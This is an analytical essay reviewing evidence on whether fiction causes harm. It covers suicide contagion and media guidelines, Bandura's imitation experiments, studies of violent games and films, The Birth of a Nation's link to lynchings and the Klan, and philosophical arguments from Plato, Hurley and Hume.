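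In 2019, the World Health Organization and the National Action Alliance for Suicide Prevention in the United States published advice for film and television. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues recommend that filmmakers leave out the method, show that help is available, portray characters who cope with suicidal thoughts without attempting suicide, and work with experts on the script and around the release. Their model is the Channel 4 serial *Hollyoaks*, whose writers worked with the Samaritans to change a script in 2012. Viewers could find support online during the episodes. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues warn that consulting experts does not make a portrayal safe if the production ignores the main recommendations. This advice is cautious and probably right, but much of it comes from research on news and short first-person accounts, because there is so little on drama.

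Journalists might follow media guidelines without any effect on suicides. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both reporting and deaths. The review searched for studies up to November 2025 and included those that compared the quality of reporting before and after a guideline, and those that followed suicides over time after its release. The studies of suicides have the same weaknesses as the research on *13 Reasons Why*.

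A reporting guideline could also save lives without a detectable change in a small country's yearly suicide figures. Suppose that one celebrity suicide a year raises suicides by 13% for a month, and that perfect reporting would prevent the whole rise. The yearly total would then fall by about 1%, which is far less than the ordinary variation from one year to the next.

The quality of reporting is easier to measure. The Press Council of India adopted the World Health Organization's guidelines in 2019. *Progress towards prevention of suicide in India by improving print media reporting* compares nine daily newspapers in Tamil Nadu in 2016 and 2023 and reports small improvements. In Guyana, which legally restricts reporting on suicides, Shaw, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of media interventions*, followed newspapers from 2013 to 2023 and credited the improvement to sustained work with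 journalists rather than to any one measure. Earlier reviewers had similarly found that training and collaboration worked better than a printed list. They found cases in which guidelines had prevented imitation, but few journalists knew the guidelines or thought well of them.

Canadian experts have tried that kind of collaboration. *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) examined what followed and concluded that the media need a more fundamental change, towards stories about survival rather than death.

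## Fiction accused of glamorizing violence and cruelty

The advice to filmmakers about suicide is based on the idea that how a story presents an act matters, as well as whether it includes the act. Critics of violent entertainment often overlook this. A film may show cruelty, make it look attractive or present it as right, and a complaint about one of these may make no sense when applied to another.

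### Showing cruelty, glamorizing it and endorsing it

A work depicts cruelty when it shows people inflicting or suffering it. *All Quiet on the Western Front*, the 1930 film of Erich Maria Remarque's novel about German soldiers in the First World War, is full of killing that looks wretched and pointless. A work glamorizes cruelty when it makes those who commit it, or their way of life, look enviable. *The Godfather* (1972) does this for the Mafia, whose killers are dignified, loyal and well dressed, although the story also follows the moral ruin of a decent young man. A work endorses cruelty when it presents it as right. *The Birth of a Nation*, D. W. Griffith's 1915 silent film about the American Civil War and its aftermath, does this. According to Facing History & Ourselves' *The Influence of "The Birth of a Nation"*, the film glorified the Ku Klux Klan as the saviours of the South from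 freed slaves, whom it portrayed as brutish. Thomas Dixon, who wrote the novel behind the film, said his object was "to teach the North".

In small Illinois towns around 1930, Peterson and Thurstone measured schoolchildren's attitudes toward a subject before and after they saw a film about it (*Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children*, 1933). Pupils filled in a form by marking the statements they agreed with. Each statement had a value from about 0 to 11, and a pupil's score was the median value of the marked statements. A week or two later they saw the film at the local cinema, and they usually filled in the form again the next day. For gambling and bootlegging, pupils instead compared pairs of offenders and said which one deserved the harsher punishment.

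| Film | Subject | Pupils | Change after the film | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Birth of a Nation* | Black Americans | 434 | 1.48 steps less favourable | 62% of the change left after five months |
| *All Quiet on the Western Front* | War | 214 | 0.68 steps less favourable | More favourable than before the film, after eight months |
| *The Criminal Code* | Punishing criminals | 276 | 0.50 steps more lenient | 78% left after nine months |
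| *Alibi* | Punishing criminals | 352 | No measurable change | Not followed up |
| *Street of Chance* | Gambling | 240 | Gamblers judged much more harshly | Partly faded after five months |
| *Hide Out* | Bootlegging and prohibition | 254 | No measurable change | Not followed up |

The film that endorsed cruelty had the largest effect in the series. Before seeing it, the average pupil's view was close to the statement that one cannot condemn all Black people for what some of them do. Afterwards the average had moved most of the way to a statement professing no interest in their social standing. By contrast, the killing in *All Quiet on the Western Front* made pupils like war less. *Street of Chance* made them judge gambling more severely even though its hero is a likeable gambler, so an attractive character does not necessarily make his conduct attractive. Public alarm did not predict the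 results either. Critics had attacked *Hide Out* for its portrait of a college bootlegger, and the censors of a large city had banned *Alibi*, but neither film changed the pupils' views.

These experiments are weakened by using each school as its own comparison, because anything else that changed pupils' minds between the two questionnaires would count as an effect of the film. Other influences are unlikely to explain a large shift within eight days, the interval for *The Birth of a Nation*, but they are a serious problem over months. The pupils who saw *All Quiet on the Western Front* later moved 0.90 steps back towards approving of war, more than the film had moved them away from it. Peterson and Thurstone could not explain this and supposed that some other propaganda had reached the town. The percentages in the last column of the table may therefore mix the film's lasting effect with other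 influences.

The pupils who saw *The Birth of a Nation* lived in Crystal Lake, a town with no Black residents, and their school superintendent thought that very few had ever met a Black person. They therefore had little experience of their own to compare with Griffith's portrayal. The experiment also could not show how they would have acted toward Black people, since none lived in the town.

### Filmed models in the laboratory

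Albert Bandura, the psychologist behind social learning theory, ran the best-known experiments on whether children copy on-screen violence. In 1963 he, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross reported on 96 children at a Californian nursery school. Some watched an adult attack a large inflatable doll in the same room, some saw a film of the attack, some saw a film in which the attacker was dressed as a cartoon cat, and a comparison group saw no attack. An experimenter then slightly annoyed each child by taking away some attractive toys and led the child to a room containing a similar doll. Over the next twenty minutes, the average aggression score was 99 for children who had seen the cat, 92 for those who had seen the other film, 83 for those who had watched the adult in person and 54 for the comparison group.

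Two years later Bandura tested how rewarding or punishing the attacker in a film affects imitation. Each of 66 children watched one of three versions, in which the adult was praised and given sweets, scolded, or neither. Children who saw the scolding copied the attack least. Bandura then offered all the children small rewards for showing him what the adult had done, and the groups did about equally well. In the terms used for suicide, a plain depiction was enough to teach the acts, and the rewards and punishments in the film mainly affected whether children performed them.

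Critics object that hitting a doll is not violence. Psychologists usually define aggression as behaviour meant to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm, and an inflatable doll that bounces back up is a toy made for hitting. The children may have thought the film was showing them how to use the doll, or that the experimenters wanted them to join in. They had no chance to hurt anyone, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped if a child had cried.

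The objection is a good reason not to use the experiments to explain crime, but it does not affect their main result. The children repeated odd movements and phrases that they were unlikely to have invented, so they must have got them from the adult or the film. The experiments are strong evidence that young children copy specific acts from a screen within minutes, but weak evidence about violence towards people.

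Later researchers mostly used older subjects and other measures, but the difficulty has persisted. In the typical experiment, according to Dahl and DellaVigna's *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), children or college students who see a short violent clip then behave more aggressively than those who saw a peaceful one. Because subjects are randomly assigned, these experiments are good evidence of a brief effect on aggressiveness, but they cannot show whether the effect leads to more crime. Some experiments tested catharsis, the idea, which goes back to Aristotle's theory of tragedy, that watching violence gets rid of violent feelings. Most psychologists accepted it until about 1960, but experiments since then have given it little support.

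Even the brief effect of violent games is in doubt. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) report in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* that publication bias led people to overstate the results of more than a hundred experiments.

### Following young people who play violent games

If violent entertainment makes people more aggressive in the long term, the effect should show up in studies that follow them over months or years. Most of these studies concern games. Researchers ask children how much they play violent games, then measure their aggression at the time and again later. They then test whether children who played more violent games became more aggressive than expected from their earlier behaviour.

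*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 studies with more than 17,000 participants, whose average age ranged from nine to nineteen across studies. The gap between measurements ranged from three months to four years. The outcome was physical aggression, such as hitting someone or being sent to the principal for fighting. According to Washington State Magazine's *the evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression*, this information came from children, parents, teachers and peers.

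They measured the effect with a standardized regression coefficient, the number of standard deviations by which later aggression rises for each additional standard deviation of violent play. It was 0.106 after allowing for earlier aggression, and 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.102) after allowing for everything else the studies had recorded. On the lower figure, one standard deviation more of violent gaming would move a child from the exact middle of his year for fighting to ahead of about 53% of his classmates. Jay Hull, one of the three researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was relatively small but statistically reliable.

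Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson then pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a coefficient of 0.059 (0.034 to 0.084). They faulted Prescott and colleagues for missing several studies and for using some effect sizes larger than the original papers reported. Ferguson also doubted that *13 Reasons Why* had led to suicides. The team had published its plan of analysis in advance, which made it harder to choose a method that gave the answer they expected.

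The two estimates are close, with overlapping intervals, and the disagreement is mainly about what such a small number means. Drummond and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to support a real effect, because flaws in the studies could easily produce a number that size. They admit that others would set the threshold elsewhere. One of the journal's reviewers wanted 0.04 and another wanted 0.20.

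Their stronger argument is that better studies produce smaller estimates. They gave each study a point for good practices such as using a clinically tested measure of aggression, relying on independent ratings of how violent a game is, and asking more than one person about the child. In studies with more of these features, the coefficient was 0.012 (−0.010 to 0.034), indistinguishable from zero. The average was 0.114 in studies whose introductions cited no contrary evidence and 0.032 in the others, so a researcher's expectations may well affect the result. However, the comparison of better and worse studies was exploratory, and researchers already committed to one side of the argument chose the list of good practices.

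Drummond and colleagues also found a slightly smaller effect in studies with longer gaps, and took this as evidence against the idea that harm accumulates. This is weak evidence, because a survey may record what a child played at thirteen and how he behaved at seventeen but not what he played in between. One would then expect the link to weaken over time even if each year of violent games did some harm.

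Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, avoided a common problem by asking different people about games and conduct. They asked 1,004 British teenagers aged fourteen and fifteen which games they had been playing, rated the games' violence using official age ratings, and asked each teenager's carer about aggressive behaviour in the past month. They found no link between violent games and aggression. But a survey of this size would miss a true coefficient of about 0.06 roughly half the time, so the result is much stronger evidence against a large effect than against a tiny one.

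Researchers still dispute these analyses. In 2025, defenders of a link between violent games and aggression reanalyzed data in which others had found no relationship. They changed how a game's violence was coded, dropped statistical controls that they thought removed part of the real effect, and found a relationship. A Czech study that followed adolescents over time is also in dispute. Hedrih (2024), in *Study finds little evidence linking violent video games to increased aggression*, reports that the more physically aggressive adolescents played somewhat more violent games, as one would expect if aggressive children choose them. A later reanalysis found that exposure to violent games was followed by lower scores for understanding other people's feelings, but not for sharing those feelings. Because the results depend so much on how analysts handle the data, any effect is probably small.

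Random assignment would give stronger evidence of cause. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) had adults play either a violent or a peaceful game regularly for two months, and compared them with people who played neither. They tested aggression, empathy, sexist attitudes and impulsivity before and after. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether violent fiction changes people's dispositions. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects of violent video games?* lists it among the studies that found no significant effect. But the study had fewer than a hundred participants, all adults, so it cannot rule out a small effect or one that occurs only in children.

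Professional bodies have reached similar conclusions in more cautious language. In 2015 a task force of the American Psychological Association linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force on Violent Media* reports that many scholars thought the task force's wording made the evidence for aggression sound conclusive. In 2017 the association's media psychology division advised journalists and officials not to blame violent crimes on games. In 2020 the association restated its view that violent games have a small, reliable link with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but that there is too little evidence to attribute violence to them.

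### Violent films and assaults on the same day

If the laboratory effect carried over to ordinary life, there should be more assaults on evenings when millions of people watch a violent film. The economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna tested this for the United States from 1995 to 2004. They took ratings of film violence, on a scale from 0 to 10, from a parents' website and estimated daily audiences from box-office takings. Because violent blockbusters open irregularly and earn most of their money in the first few weekends, the audience for very violent films ranged from almost zero on some weekends to 12 million on others. They compared these audiences with police reports of assaults and intimidation on the same days.

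Violent crime was lower when more people were watching violent films. Between six in the evening and midnight, it fell by 1.3% for each million people who saw a very violent film and by 1.1% for each million who saw a mildly violent one. Between midnight and six in the morning, it fell by 1.9% and 2.1% respectively. Non-violent films had no significant effect. Researchers calculated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

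Bad weather could fill cinemas and keep people from fighting, so Dahl and DellaVigna controlled for weather, season and popular television broadcasts. They also predicted each weekend's audience from the following weekend's, which removes the influence of anything that affected attendance on a particular day. The estimated fall in crime became somewhat larger. Assaults did not rise on the Monday and Tuesday after a busy weekend, or in the next three weeks, so the films had not simply delayed them.

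Crime fell in the evening because potential offenders were in the cinema, and young men, who commit much of the violence, are especially likely to choose violent films. Dahl and DellaVigna call this voluntary incapacitation. But it cannot explain why crime was still lower after midnight, when the audience had left. They think this is because people who spend the evening at the cinema drink less. The fall was larger for assaults involving alcohol or drugs, and larger among offenders just over the legal drinking age than among those just under it.

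None of this shows that the films themselves had no bad influence. To separate the content of a film from the effect of spending the evening at it, Dahl and DellaVigna wrote the change in violence per viewer as

β = x(α_y − σ_y) + (1 − x)(α_o − σ_o)

Here x is the share of the audience in the group most drawn to violent films, called the young. α is the amount of violence viewers commit after the film, and σ is the amount they would have committed after the activity the film replaced. The subscripts y and o stand for the young and everybody else.

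Suppose, for example, that every 1,000 young people commit 10 assaults after an evening at a bar, 4 after a comedy and 5 after a violent film, and that nobody else commits any. The violent film is then worse than the comedy for young viewers. But if young people make up 80% of the violent film's audience and only 30% of the comedy's, the violent film prevents 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 4 assaults per 1,000 viewers compared with an evening at a bar, and the comedy prevents 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8. The violent film therefore looks like the better influence in the crime figures.

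A researcher who knows the make-up of each audience can calculate the effect of the violence on screen. If the two films had the same influence on a given viewer, the violent one should have prevented 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 assaults, but it prevented only 4. The effect of the violence is the difference, 0.8 assaults. Dahl and DellaVigna used information about who watches which films to estimate this difference in the real data. They found what they call indirect evidence that film violence increases violent crime, although keeping people away from more dangerous activities had a larger effect.

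The net fall in crime is well supported. The estimate of the harmful part is less secure because it depends on assumptions about the audience, and it does not show whether viewers imitated what they saw or were just worked up. *Advertising, Movies and Crime*, an abstract for a research seminar, reports that violent crime rose with violent films in some local markets, fell in others and did not change significantly in the rest.

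The study also provides little evidence about lasting change. It compares one weekend with another, so it would not detect whether decades of violent films had made the whole population a little more violent, since that would affect both weekends.

### The tour of *The Birth of a Nation*

To find a lasting effect, researchers need to compare places that saw a film with similar places that did not. That is hard now because popular films open everywhere at once. *The Birth of a Nation* needed two projectors, a full orchestra and a large theatre, so touring companies took it from town to town. Between 1915 and 1919 it reached 621 counties, in every state but Kansas, where the governor had banned it. Many people who wanted to see it had to wait months or years.

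Ang (2023), in *The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate*, used newspaper advertisements to find out when *The Birth of a Nation* first reached each county. The timing depended mostly on population, distance from big cities and the size of the local theatres. This matters because a rise in violence would prove little if distributors had sent the film first to the places with the most racial hatred. Ang compared each county before and after the film came, and with other counties in the same state in the same week. This removes the effects of permanent differences between counties and of any statewide wave of violence.

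In the month after the film arrived, the rate of lynchings was about four times the average, and race riots also increased about fourfold. The 600 or more counties had seen only two lynchings between them in the previous six months, so violence had not already been rising there. Ang also checked *Mickey*, a hugely popular comedy of 1918, and found little sign that its arrival increased violence.

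These multiples are based on very small numbers. The increase in the first month amounts to three or four extra lynchings across all 621 counties, and only 15 counties had a lynching or a riot in the year after the film came. By the usual test, the rise in lynchings is not quite significant (p = 0.06) and the rise in riots is far from significant (p = 0.30). Ang therefore also gave the counties random arrival dates 500 times. Only two of these 500 fake tours produced a rise in lynchings as large as the real one, so chance is unlikely to explain it. For riots, 7.4% of the fake tours produced a rise as large as the real one. The evidence that the film triggered some lynchings is fairly good, but the figure of four times is very uncertain.

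The counties where violence followed the film were more often in the former Confederacy and had more past racial violence. Ang suggests that the film helped existing racists act together, which resembles triggering.

The original Klan collapsed in the 1870s. William Simmons founded a new one in Georgia in November 1915, just before Griffith's film opened in Atlanta, and advertised for members beside the cinema listings. The new Klan wore white robes and burned crosses. The original had no standard costume and, as far as historians know, never burned a cross. Both practices came from Griffith's film or Dixon's novel, so there is no reasonable doubt that the new Klan imitated fiction in these respects.

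It is harder to show that the film made people join the Klan. By 1930, 56% of the counties on the tour had had a chapter, compared with 25% of the others. But towns that could attract the film may have been more likely to get a chapter anyway, so Ang used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a county saw the film but has no other connection with the Klan. His instrument was whether the county had a theatre in 1914. He estimated that showing the film raised a county's chance of having a chapter by 66 percentage points.

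He checks this in two ways. In Kansas, where nobody could show the film, counties with theatres were no more likely to get a chapter. Across the country, theatres that opened before the tour predict chapters, but those that opened after it do not.

The estimate is still too high to take literally. In counties where few people belonged to a church, the method gives an increase of 101 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability. Ang thinks that missing records of some screenings inflate the figure, and that the true effect may lie between it and the result of the simpler comparison. The Klan also spread widely without the film, so the film cannot have been necessary, whatever it added elsewhere. According to his figures, about 620 of the 972 counties with a chapter had not been on the tour. Kansas itself had 1.5 to 2 times as many Klan members per capita as neighbouring Nebraska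 and Missouri.

The timing raises another question. Only five chapters are known from before the end of 1919, by which time the tour was over, but there were more than a thousand by 1925. In between, the Klan had set up a recruiting department. The economist Robert Kaestner, in *A Critique of “The Birth of a Nation”* (2023), argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall, and he calls Ang's analysis ill-conceived and misleading. Klan recruiters would have had reason to visit prosperous towns with a big theatre. Ang's Kansas check addresses this, but a moderate relationship could easily go undetected in a single state with 105 counties. Most likely, the film made the Klan familiar and admired in many places, recruiters took advantage of this, and the effect was well below 66 points.

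Ang's evidence is least certain on changes in attitude. The film did not affect how counties voted. A 1946 poll found less support for banning the Klan in states where the film had been widely shown, and in surveys from the 1970s both white and other respondents in counties where it had been shown expressed colder feelings about Black people. By then, half a century of other events, including the presence of the Klan itself, could also have shaped attitudes, so nobody can say whether the film changed them directly. The Crystal Lake experiment is better evidence on this question because it measured the same people shortly before and after they saw the film.

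*The Birth of a Nation* encouraged reconciliation between North and South as well as hatred. Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation Narratives*, found that the film made public language more patriotic and less divisive between the two regions, and that more men enlisted in the army where it had played. In the film, white people from both sides of the Civil War unite against Black people, so its message of reconciliation was also racist.

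### Crimes that resemble films

Newspapers often report that a criminal copied a film. Ang relates that a white man in Indiana reportedly left a showing of *The Birth of a Nation* and immediately shot a fifteen-year-old Black schoolboy. In a better-known case, John Hinckley shot and wounded President Ronald Reagan and three other men in 1981. He had repeatedly watched *Taxi Driver* (1976), in which a lonely man plans to kill a presidential candidate, and had become obsessed with one of its actors, Jodie Foster. He wrote to her that he hoped to win her admiration.

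Such a case looks more convincing than it is because we hear only about the viewers who committed crimes. *The Birth of a Nation* sold about 15 million tickets on its tour. If its audience had killed at a rate of, say, 6 per 100,000 people a year, two or three of them would have killed someone on the day they saw it even if the film had no effect. The same reasoning applies to the copies of *Werther* found beside the dead. The Indiana shooting is stronger evidence than a coincidence of dates, since the victim belonged to the group the film vilified and the attack came within minutes. It still does not show whether the man would have attacked somebody else that month if he had not seen the film.

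A criminal's own account of a film's influence is also weak evidence, because he may want to shift the blame, and his lawyers may want him to. Hinckley's defence showed *Taxi Driver* to the jury, which found him not guilty by reason of insanity. People who are already violent or disturbed may be drawn to films about people like themselves. Hinckley had a serious mental illness and had earlier followed President Jimmy Carter from city to city. *Taxi Driver* very probably shaped his fantasies and the form of his crime, the equivalent of method transmission. His case alone cannot show whether he would have harmed anyone without the film.

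### How large the effects are

The studies measured such different things that no single figure can cover them all.

| Finding | Size | What changed | How well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young children copy a filmed attack on a doll | Score of 92, against 54 for children who saw no attack | An act, within minutes | Well supported, but not as evidence of violence towards people |
| Young people who play violent games fight more later | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, and about 0.01 in the better studies | A tendency to act aggressively | Poorly supported beyond a very small effect |
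| Violent films reduce assaults on the same night | 1.1 to 2.1% for each million viewers | An act, for one night | Well supported as a net effect |
| *The Birth of a Nation* triggered lynchings | Three or four more in the first month of each county's showing, taken together | An act, mostly where racial violence already had a history | Fairly well supported, though the size is uncertain |
| *The Birth of a Nation* helped the Klan to spread | At most 66 percentage points, and probably much less | Membership of a violent organization | Plausible, but disputed |
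| *The Birth of a Nation* made pupils more hostile to Black people | 1.48 steps on a scale of about 11 | An attitude, still partly present after five months | Fairly well supported in one town |

The largest and longest-lasting changes were in attitude and allegiance, and they followed *The Birth of a Nation*, a film that endorsed cruelty towards a real group, Black Americans. The film was presented as history, and President Woodrow Wilson reportedly praised it as true. Viewers who believed it acquired false beliefs about Black Americans and the Klan, which they could apply to people they met. An ordinary thriller teaches its viewers nothing comparable about anyone, so it would be a mistake to generalise from this film to other violent films.

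The surveys of players come closest to measuring a disposition in the strict sense, because they cover conduct in ordinary life over months. Their estimates range from a very small effect to none.

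## Whether fiction can pass on a harmful disposition

People who fear that fiction corrupts its readers usually fear for their character, and they often cite the Werther effect in support. But the Werther effect is a rise in particular acts over a few weeks, and a corrupted character is a disposition that lasts for years. To get from one to the other, a critic of fiction needs six premises:

1. Harmful acts rise after some works of fiction.
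2. The fiction causes the rise.
3. It does so because people imitate a character.
4. What these people acquire is a lasting disposition, and not only the impulse to a single act.
5. Ordinary readers and viewers acquire it, and not only people already at risk.
6. The same holds for cruelty in general, and not only for suicide.

Anyone who accepts all six claims has to conclude that a cruel enough novel can make an ordinary reader crueller. But the evidence gets weaker further down the list, so one can accept that some stories trigger suicides and still reject that conclusion.

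### From a rise in deaths to a single viewer

Harmful acts have increased after some works of fiction appeared, and in a few cases the work probably caused at least part of the increase. Self-harm among American girls increased after *13 Reasons Why* was released, and lynchings increased in counties after *The Birth of a Nation* was shown there. Researchers found no clear increase after many other works, so the first two premises are true of particular stories but not of fiction in general.

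Even a real rise implies very little about any one viewer. Suppose that 6 in every 100,000 young people die by suicide each year (an invented figure). That is 60 per million a year, or 5 per million a month. If a series raises the rate by 18% for one month, the pooled estimate for *13 Reasons Why*, the number of additional deaths is

5 × 0.18 = 0.9

or about one for every million young people. If only a fifth of them watched, and all the additional deaths were among viewers, there would be about 4.5 for every million viewers. In a country with 20 million young people, 18 more would die, which is reason enough to take care over how a series portrays a death. But it is poor evidence that the series changed the character of the people who watched it, since more than 999,990 in every million viewers neither died nor would have died.

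The total also cannot show who bore the added risk. Everyone's risk may have grown by 18%. Or 10,000 people in each million may have already been in crisis and accounted for 4 of the 5 expected deaths, and the series may have raised their risk by 22.5% without affecting the other 990,000. Both cases produce 0.9 additional deaths per million. The few studies of individuals favour the second. Hawton's group found no sign that *Casualty* had prompted self-harm in patients with no history of it, and in Till's experiment suicidal thoughts increased among viewers who had started with more of them than most.

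The timing is also evidence against a lasting disposition. The best-supported rises in suicide faded within weeks, whereas a young person who had acquired a new tendency to despair would still have it months later. Ordinary viewers may still have been affected, because a slight shift in what a million people think about suicide might cause no deaths for years. To find such a shift, researchers would have to measure attitudes repeatedly, which they have seldom done for suicide.

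### Plato on playing a part

The oldest argument that fiction forms character is still one of the best, though much of it concerns performers, not readers. It comes from Plato's *Republic*, written in the early fourth century BC, in which Socrates plans the education of the guardians, the soldiers and rulers of an imagined city. In the third book Socrates distinguishes narration, in which the poet speaks as himself, from imitation, in which he speaks as a character. The *Iliad* begins as narration, but Homer soon speaks as Chryses, an old priest who wants his daughter back, and tries to make his hearers forget that Homer is talking. Tragedy and comedy consist entirely of imitation.

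Socrates then asks whether guardians should be good mimics. He decides that they may play brave, sober and pious men but not cowards, drunkards or madmen, because imitations that continue from youth far into life "settle down into habits and (second) nature" and affect body, speech and thought. A good man telling a story will gladly speak as another good man, but will be embarrassed to speak as a man worse than himself, except in jest. If a poet arrives who can imitate anything, the citizens will pour myrrh on his head, crown him with wool and send him to another city.

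This part of the argument is about performing. Greek boys learned poetry by reciting it aloud, so a boy who studied Homer had to speak as Achilles in a rage. In the same passage, Socrates says the guardians must know about bad and mad people, and he forbids only acting like them. A silent reader of a novel with a cruel hero falls somewhere between knowing about such a man and playing him. Plato also worries about audiences. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates censors stories that might harm young listeners, including scenes in which heroes lament, and in the tenth book he argues that people who enjoy weeping with a tragic hero will find it harder to control their own grief.

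Plato's only evidence is an appeal to what everyone has noticed. His list of bad models should make a modern reader cautious, since it includes women who quarrel, grieve or give birth, and slaves doing their work. He also bans the imitation of blacksmiths, thunder and neighing horses on the ground that each citizen should do one job, so part of his objection is not about wickedness.

Plato's claim can be tested. If playing a part forms character, then people who act out violence should change more than people who watch it. Video games let millions of young people act it out for hours a week. The surveys that followed such players found an effect of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, and nearly none in the better studies. Kühn's team assigned adults to play a violent game for two months, and the adults did not become measurably more aggressive. A supporter of Plato could reply that two months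 is not "from youth far into life", or that pressing buttons is not the same as speaking a villain's words with feeling. Both replies are fair, but the theory still has no modern evidence in its favour.

### Hurley on automatic imitation

Susan Hurley, a philosopher who worked closely with psychologists, proposed in *Imitation, Media Violence, and Freedom of Speech* (2004) that people copy what they see automatically and mostly without noticing, so they need not be playing a part. Her revised version, *Bypassing conscious control* (2006), draws on a wide range of experiments. Fourteen-month-old infants who watched an adult switch on a light panel with the forehead did the same a week later. Two-year-olds who saw someone use a rake inefficiently copied the mistake, while chimpanzees turned the rake over. Adults told to point to their nose when they heard the word "nose" made errors when the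 experimenter pointed somewhere else. People working beside a partner who rubbed her foot began to rub their own.

She argued from this that violent entertainment deserves much less legal protection than political argument. Liberal governments may restrict conduct that harms others, but they give speech extra protection even when it does harm, partly because they assume that listeners think about what they hear and decide how to react. That assumption fails if viewers copy violence without deciding to. She denied that her argument was paternalistic, because her concern was the people whom viewers might hurt. She did not call for censorship, mentioned self-regulation and civil lawsuits as alternatives, and held that viewers remain responsible for what they do.

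Some of Hurley's evidence is now in doubt. She relied on experiments in which people who had read words about old age walked more slowly, and people who had thought about professors scored better on a quiz. When other laboratories repeated these experiments in the 2010s, they found little or no effect. The evidence that people copy simple gestures has held up better, but people have little reason to suppress a gesture, and most have strong reasons to suppress an urge to hit someone. Hurley accepted that normal adults suppress much of their tendency to imitate, especially when they are busy with something else.

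Her estimate of the harm was also much higher than later ones. She cited a 1994 meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.31 between media violence and aggression. Under the conversion she used, if half of all people behaved aggressively, about 65% of heavy viewers and 34% of light viewers would do so. The same conversion turns 0.08, from the more favourable of the recent analyses of games, into 54% and 46%. The comparison is rough, because the older figure mixes laboratory experiments with surveys and covers television and film, while the newer one allows for how aggressive the children were to begin with, which is one reason to prefer it.

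Automatic copying would explain an act soon after a film, but not a change of character. To connect the two, Hurley used the psychologist Rowell Huesmann's idea of scripts, which are patterns of behaviour that a child picks up by watching and repeats until they become automatic. The main evidence is a study that followed American boys from the age of eight. Those who preferred violent television at eight were more aggressive ten years later, while early aggression did not strongly predict later viewing. By thirty, the boys with the strongest early preference were the most likely to have been convicted of a serious crime. This is the right kind of evidence for a disposition because it covers 22 years of ordinary life, and the researchers allowed for intelligence, social class and the parents' aggressiveness. However, the pattern did not hold for girls, and a taste for violent programmes at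 eight may be an early sign of a temperament that would have led to trouble anyway.

Hurley also separates several processes that people lump together as imitation. In full imitation, someone learns a new act by watching another person and copies both the goal and the way of reaching it. In emulation, the observer adopts the goal but works out the means alone. In stimulus enhancement, another person's action only draws attention to something that triggers a response the observer had already learned. These distinctions complicate the premise that viewers imitate a character. A teenager who has thought about suicide for months does not learn a new goal from a television drama. The story may only return his attention to the subject at a bad moment, and so trigger his act without his copying anyone. The larger rises among people who resembled the character suggest that identification is sometimes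 involved, but the rise among boys after a series about a girl does not fit that explanation.

Hurley also drew the line between news and entertainment in an awkward place. She would protect violent news even if it had effects such as imitative suicide, because voters need to know what has happened. Yet the evidence for the Werther effect is stronger for news of real deaths than for fiction, so her rule would protect the stories with the better-documented harm and leave fiction open to regulation. Research on imitation does not justify this distinction, though the importance of truth and democracy may.

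### What readers refuse to imagine

Aristotle wrote in the *Poetics* that tragedy works through pity and fear to achieve a catharsis of such emotions. Most readers take this as a reply to his teacher, Plato. On the usual interpretation, spectators discharge feelings that would otherwise build up, and go home calmer. Other scholars think he meant that tragedy clarifies or trains the emotions, and he does not define catharsis in the surviving text. Hurley rejected the discharge theory, to which experiments have given little support.

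Aristotle shared some of Plato's worry about fiction. In the *Politics* he wanted to keep boys away from comedy until they were old enough to drink with the men. But his ethics contains an objection to the idea that reading corrupts. He held that people become just by doing just things and brave by doing brave ones. On this view, a person who reads a cruel novel gets no practice in cruelty, because reading it is not a cruel act.

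Hurley would have answered that imagining is a form of practice, as it is for athletes and musicians who improve by rehearsing a movement in their heads. But this kind of practice improves skill. Someone who imagines a punch a thousand times may learn to throw it better without becoming any more willing to hit a person. A reader picks up a disposition from a villain's conduct only by coming to want what the villain wants or to approve of it, and there is some reason to think readers resist this.

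David Hume noticed the resistance in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* explains that he saw a difference between imagining strange facts and imagining strange morals. PhilPapers' *Imaginative Resistance* gives the standard example. We accept a story in which Giselda has had her fourth child, just as we accept hobbits, but we tend to balk if the story adds that she was right to kill the baby because it was a girl. *Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance* (2021) quotes the philosopher Richard Moran's example of a rewritten *Macbeth*. We could accept a version in which Macbeth did not have Duncan murdered, but it would be much harder to go along with one in which the murder was unfortunate only because it disturbed Macbeth's sleep.

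Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, argues that readers in such cases are unwilling rather than unable to imagine what the author asks. Anyone can suppose for the sake of argument that killing girls is right, but imagining it requires taking part in the thought, and readers hold back because they suspect that the author is recommending the view for the real world. If she is right, readers notice when a story endorses cruelty and resist the endorsement.

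This resistance makes it harder for fiction to pass on cruelty, but does not always prevent it. A reader who already thinks the cruelty is right has nothing to resist. *The Godfather* makes gangsters enviable without requiring viewers to accept that murder is right, so they have no such claim to reject. Stephen Yablo has pointed out that people also resist some claims unrelated to morality, which suggests that the resistance may not be a moral defence at all.

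An author can also get past the reader's conscience by changing the facts. Viewers who believed Griffith's false picture of Black Americans could applaud the Klan without giving up any moral principle, even that it is wrong to terrorise innocent people. Hume and Gendler agree that readers accept invented facts easily, which makes falsehoods about real people more dangerous than wicked opinions.

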